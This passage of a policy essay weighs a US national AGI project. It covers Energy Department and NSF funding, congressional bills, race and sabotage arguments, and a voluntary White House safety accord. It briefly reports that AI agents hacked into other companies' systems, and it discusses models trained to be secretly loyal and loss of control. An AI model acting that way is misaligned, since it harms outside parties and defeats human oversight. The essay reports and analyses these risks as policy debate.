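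Wilkinson reported that both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request and that a Senate draft in November capped funding for Genesis-related work at about $467.8 million. Congress had not passed a final bill, and a stopgap law was keeping the department at its 2026 budget until December 11. Gil's position was roughly "Without a doubt, we're limited," though he said he didn't like complaining about it.

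Other agencies have promised more. In July the White House announced that 20 of them had committed over $5 billion. UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), an article that a lobbying firm's associate vice president wrote for a group of universities and companies, cautioned that it was unclear where the money would come from. Congressional staff worried that agencies would take it from programs Congress had already funded.

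The Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million to the mission in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The 2027 commitment would be nearly three times what the Senate draft would give the Energy Department for the mission that year. A civilian agency that relies on the Pentagon for its largest contribution may find it hard to turn down the Pentagon's priorities, whatever the order says about who leads.

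The sharpest dispute is over whether Genesis takes money from other research. The reporter Adrian Cho found people who follow the Office of Science worried about this, and one warned, "We can't abandon the rest of science." At a House hearing in July, members cited a report in *Nature* alleging that officials were shifting about $1.5 billion at the National Science Foundation toward White House initiatives such as Genesis. Kratsios didn't deny the report. He said the White House doesn't decide which individual proposals receive funding, and referred questions about the allocation to the foundation.

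Concerns about the rest of the department's science budget also came up in AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), an interview with Gil. Part of the first $320 million for Genesis seems to have gone to AI programs the department had already planned, rather than being newly diverted, and Zhang noted that some of the awards had first opened in 2024. But IFP found that most of the early funding came from the department's regular budget or the laboratories' own research funds. When that budget doesn't grow, a new priority has to displace existing work. An AGI project would need far more money, so competition for funds would be much worse unless Congress paid for the project separately.

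### The National Science Foundation's model

Unlike the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) runs no weapons laboratories and mostly funds outside researchers, many of them at universities. Its most relevant program for a national AGI project is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared resource for researchers that it launched as a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits.

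A professor who wants to use NAIRR submits a proposal. If reviewers accept it, she receives time on a government supercomputer or credits for a commercial cloud, and sometimes access to datasets, models and training for her students. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support for the pilot and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. Several hundred projects have used the pilot. The Energy Department contributes computing and helps run a secure branch for sensitive data, so it already works with the NSF, the other civilian candidate.

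The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) grew out of a 2020 campaign for a national research cloud by Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who worried that only a few rich companies could afford to study advanced AI. University leaders, AI companies and members of both parties have since supported the idea, and the Trump administration endorsed NAIRR in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Supporters want students outside the richest universities to have a chance at AI research, and academics to be able to examine how models fail and publish what they find.

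NAIRR is tiny next to a frontier company. A federal task force estimated in January 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend that much about every day and a half in 2026. In September 2026 the NSF announced an operations center for NAIRR, a step from the pilot toward a lasting program. The center is meant to coordinate the resource and bring in more users, but it doesn't close the gap in computing.

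NAIRR, as it now works, would not produce AGI even if it were much bigger. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips working on one job for weeks or months, and a permanent team to fix problems as they arise. NAIRR divides its computing among hundreds of researchers with separate questions, and it has no team of its own to build a model. The NSF could turn it into an AGI project only by taking the computing away from most of its users and giving it to one group, which would end the wide access that its supporters value.

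If someone else ran the AGI project, the NSF could still pay independent researchers to test the system. This would work only if the researchers were free to choose their questions. In July, UIDP observed that NAIRR increasingly appeared to serve the Genesis Mission exclusively. That may overstate the change, but the NSF has told researchers that it will route proposals that align with Genesis through its existing programs and let them seek NAIRR resources. The NSF is also less insulated from the president than its reputation suggests. In April 2026, the White House fired the National Science Board, which oversees the foundation.

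### The bills in Congress

The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a permanent basis in law. Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds introduced it in July 2023, with a House version from Anna Eshoo, Michael McCaul, Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte. The NSF would house the program office, and the White House science office would chair the interagency committee overseeing it. Supporters usually cite the task force's cost estimate of $2.6 billion over six years. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced it in the House two months later. The NSF had already started the pilot under its existing powers, and in 2025 it began looking for an organization to run the operations center.

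Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski wanted the Energy Department to lead. Their Department of Energy AI Act, from July 2024, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years for a program called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology. The laboratories would have received new computing and research centers, and the department would have studied the security risks of advanced models. The bill lapsed in January 2025, and Manchin retired. Genesis has taken up much of the same agenda, but the Senate's draft for 2027 would provide only about a fifth of the annual funding in the bill.

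Congress could adopt the approaches of both bills. The CREATE AI Act would share computing with anyone who has a good research question, while Manchin and Murkowski's Energy Department bill would have built up the government's own laboratories. Neither bill would have told an agency to build AGI, although the Energy Department bill would have provided more of the machines and staff that such a project needs.

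Genesis was created by an executive order, which the next president could easily revoke. Gil calls Genesis a decade-long effort and told Wilkinson it can't reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a testing bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer than any other bill to addressing who would control AGI. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models to an Energy Department program before release. The secretary of energy would also have to give Congress options for overseeing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill has not become law. If it did, a civilian department would be responsible for working out when the government should take over the companies' work, before any decision to do so.

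## The case against a single government project: safety researchers, AI companies and free-market critics

Many opponents of a national AGI project would object to it whichever agency was in charge. The day after the US-China Commission made its recommendation, Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, called an AGI race "a suicide race". In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he reasons that a system better than people at thinking in general would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself. He argues that nobody knows how to control such a system and that countries in a race would have no time to learn. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, AI that strengthens industry, science and defense but stays under human control.

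Tegmark overstates his case when he accuses the Commission of "scientific fraud" for treating AGI as controllable. Researchers disagree about how hard control will be, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the problem could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible. But his argument still holds if there is a substantial chance of a failure that nobody can undo. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, which gives his argument some support.

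*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a more careful version of the argument. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, a rival has a strong reason to fight before it loses, and each side has a reason to cut corners on safety. The paper concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better by racing whatever the other did.

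Which dilemma applies depends on how likely the winner is to lose control. As an invented example, suppose a country values sole possession of a controllable superintelligence at 100, mutual restraint at 80 and a catastrophe at zero. Racing alone has an expected value of 90 if the country puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent, which is better than restraint, but only 70 if it puts the chance at 30 percent, which is worse. Two officials with the same goals could therefore disagree about a race because they estimate this risk differently.

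Officials might also race when they shouldn't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that governments would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

The control argument applies unchanged to a civilian project, and it also applies to the companies now trying to build AGI. Anyone who accepts it should want everyone to stop, including the companies.

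### How China might respond

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors also argue that other countries would not let a US project finish. Eric Schmidt's co-authorship is surprising because SCSP, the think tank he founded, had proposed a large AGI cluster under a general two months earlier. The third author, Alexandr Wang, was running Scale AI at the time, which sold data services to AI developers and the Pentagon.

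Hendrycks and colleagues call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then recruit insiders to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants, and finally the data centers. Burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long but would not stop hackers or insiders. They think the threat of sabotage already restrains the major powers, and that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would upset this balance.

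They describe such a project as a compound in the US desert, full of requisitioned chips and visible to satellites. The Commission proposed nothing so specific, and private data centers are visible to satellites too. If China fears what a model could do, it has reason to sabotage OpenAI's training runs as well as the government's. A government project would, however, declare US intent, because China could no longer assume that the Americans were mainly trying to sell software.

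The sabotage theory also depends on superintelligence being decisive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review the debate in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. If he is right, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race. Rendall et al. reply that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

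China might respond by racing instead. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Provoking it would therefore do more harm than if it were already set on racing. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought point out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that pooling American chips would speed up US development, but that China might then pool its own. The American lead could stay the same, or shrink if China centralized more efficiently.

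A civilian agency would reassure Beijing only a little, especially if it were the Department of Energy, which runs weapons laboratories. The kind of open research the National Science Foundation funds would be less alarming because foreign scientists could read the results, but a project that published its methods would give up the lead it was meant to win.

### Concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the concentration of power inside the United States. Rival AI companies have the expertise to notice when one of them misbehaves, and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their best models, which gives the rest of society access to powerful AI. A single project would remove this scrutiny and competition, and tie AI more closely to the president. Insiders could also more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them, since fewer outside experts could detect it.

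Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad", but stress how uncertain they are. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is below 10 percent, which many safety researchers would reject. Someone who put it at 50 percent might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a slower, more careful project. Their comparison also assumes that several companies would stay competitive. If one pulled far ahead, its chief executive would have much of the power that Hadshar and Davidson don't want a government project to have.

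They disagree with Aschenbrenner that centralization is more or less inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, for example, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. The government can also get involved through contracts.

Most of this objection also applies to a civilian project. Civilian leadership might allow more outside scrutiny, but there would still be one developer, and the secretary of energy answers to the same president as the secretary of defense. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to training the base model, testing its safety, and sharing slightly weaker models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. They doubt such limits would hold, because a project with enough power could ignore them.

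### The safety case for one project

Other safety arguments favor centralizing. Companies that compete for customers and investors have a reason to release models before testing them properly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, arguing that it would probably be safer to put the largest training runs in one cluster with several decision-makers. One project could also pool its security budget and use government protection. Its advantage looks clearest in preventing theft, though Hadshar and Davidson caution that a single project would attract more determined spies and that the government could help protect several companies instead.

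*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a national project with three alternatives. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. In their table, "light touch" resembles the current arrangement, and "lock-in" means a lasting bad outcome such as a permanent dictatorship.

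| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they favor the policy the two already preferred. The table is still useful because it separates the risks. Barnett and Scher think a national project would be better than the companies at keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but would raise the risks of war and dictatorship. They rate the risk of losing control as high under both approaches. Someone who thinks a single project would slow down for safety would rate that risk lower, so the rating depends heavily on how the project would be run.

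In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to run such a project. She assumes that the US government has already put AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. She promises four priorities but describes three: keep assessing how hard advanced AI is to control, keep the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI.

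Her first safety feature is a reporting system that would warn leaders quickly about dangerous capabilities and protect employees who dissent. The second is a rule that any technical employee could have a training run stopped, though extending the pause would require approval from someone more senior. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block the next stage of development. Auditors would check the project's safety practices, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe. Another office would track foreign AI programs and plan for crises. The last two features are research on how to verify an international agreement and limits on using AI to speed up AI research.

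Hastings-Woodhouse divides the work between civilian and defense agencies. She wants civilians to lead the board and suggests a Department of Energy laboratory for the verification research. The NSA could carry emergency messages, and the Defense Department could house the office that tracks foreign programs. That office would be separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.

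Companies have published thresholds at which they would stop, but a company that stops alone may lose its market. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy let it lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single government project could set one threshold without the risk of losing ground to American competitors. It would still face competition from China, though, and winning that race would probably be its purpose.

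Her board would let the project continue only after seeing evidence that each model was safe, and approval would usually require more than a simple majority. She concedes that nobody can yet produce such evidence for models much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would delay AGI. A president who had promised to beat China might not accept the delay, so the board would need stronger legal protection than the National Science Board had when Trump fired its members.

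### What the companies have said

OpenAI's public statements have been the most favorable to a shared project. In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of its founders, wrote that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. They meant a project involving several governments, whereas the Commission wanted an American project.

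OpenAI has since emphasized partnership more. In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, the company proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. That November, after its chief financial officer suggested a federal backstop for data center financing, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees, but that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure.

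Also in March 2025, Anthropic recommended that the same plan include testing models for national security risks, tightening export controls on chips, and creating classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies. It also wanted the country to add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. Google asked that month for more energy, more research funding, and federal rules to replace differing state ones. Neither company asked the government to build AGI itself. In July 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere considered an international partnership between governments and companies to develop advanced AI, along with a joint safety research project.

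Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in January 2025 that the company would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year, and asked the government to fund basic research and training. Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

These requests match the companies' interests. Cheap power lowers their costs, export controls hold back Chinese competitors, and a federal law would spare them from complying with many state laws. They also want the government as a customer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026). A forced merger would threaten their owners' wealth. By late September Anthropic was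 planning a stock market listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### The White House accord

The companies now work under an arrangement much closer to what they asked for than to a national project. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Basu reports that the one-page text sets out four layers of checks, including outside audits and supervision by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

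In December Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan also includes auditors and boards, but her board could stop a training run, while the accord leaves that decision to the company.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Straits Times reported that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In a poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The newspaper also reported that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.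 The donation is a reason to want independent auditors, though it doesn't show that the money bought a lenient agreement.

Secrecy is a problem here too, even though the companies remain private. A June 2 executive order led to a separate voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. The administration kept the framework confidential, so outsiders can't see the rules or judge the reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it.

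### Who should own the companies

In mid-2026 politicians also began to discuss public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. On June 5 Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

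A government stake in an AI company is different from a national project. A government that owned a few shares could collect dividends without influencing research, while one that owned half might choose directors and steer the company toward or away from AGI. At the valuations reported in September, buying half of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $1.7 trillion, so any cheaper plan would have to take shares from existing owners or persuade them to give some up.

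In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects every version of nationalization. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft". He argues that under both, officials would decide which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to develop, whereas competition lets many firms try different ideas. He prefers to address AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulations. His point about competition is a strong argument against choosing one technical approach too early. It won't persuade safety researchers who want slower progress, some of whom would consider a sluggish government project an improvement.

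Sacks had objected to federal support in November 2025, when OpenAI's talk of a backstop caused an outcry. He wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI because the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. He was talking about loans and bankruptcy, but his argument also counts against a merger, which would leave no competitor to step in if the project went wrong.

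Public ownership would also give the government a financial reason to be lenient with the companies it regulates. If it owned half of OpenAI, it would have the same kind of conflict of interest as the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The conflict would be worse if the government built AGI itself.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw much of what a national AGI project would build. It would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. Sanders's two proposals are compatible,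 since the public could own half of a company that sold today's AI while the law stopped it from building superintelligence.

AGI that only matched human ability would not be superintelligent, so its legality would depend on the list of precursors. As the headline indicates, Reason objects that the bill goes much further, covering systems people already use.

In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. This ban would still block the kind of project Aschenbrenner has in mind, because he expects automated AI researchers to turn AGI into superintelligence.
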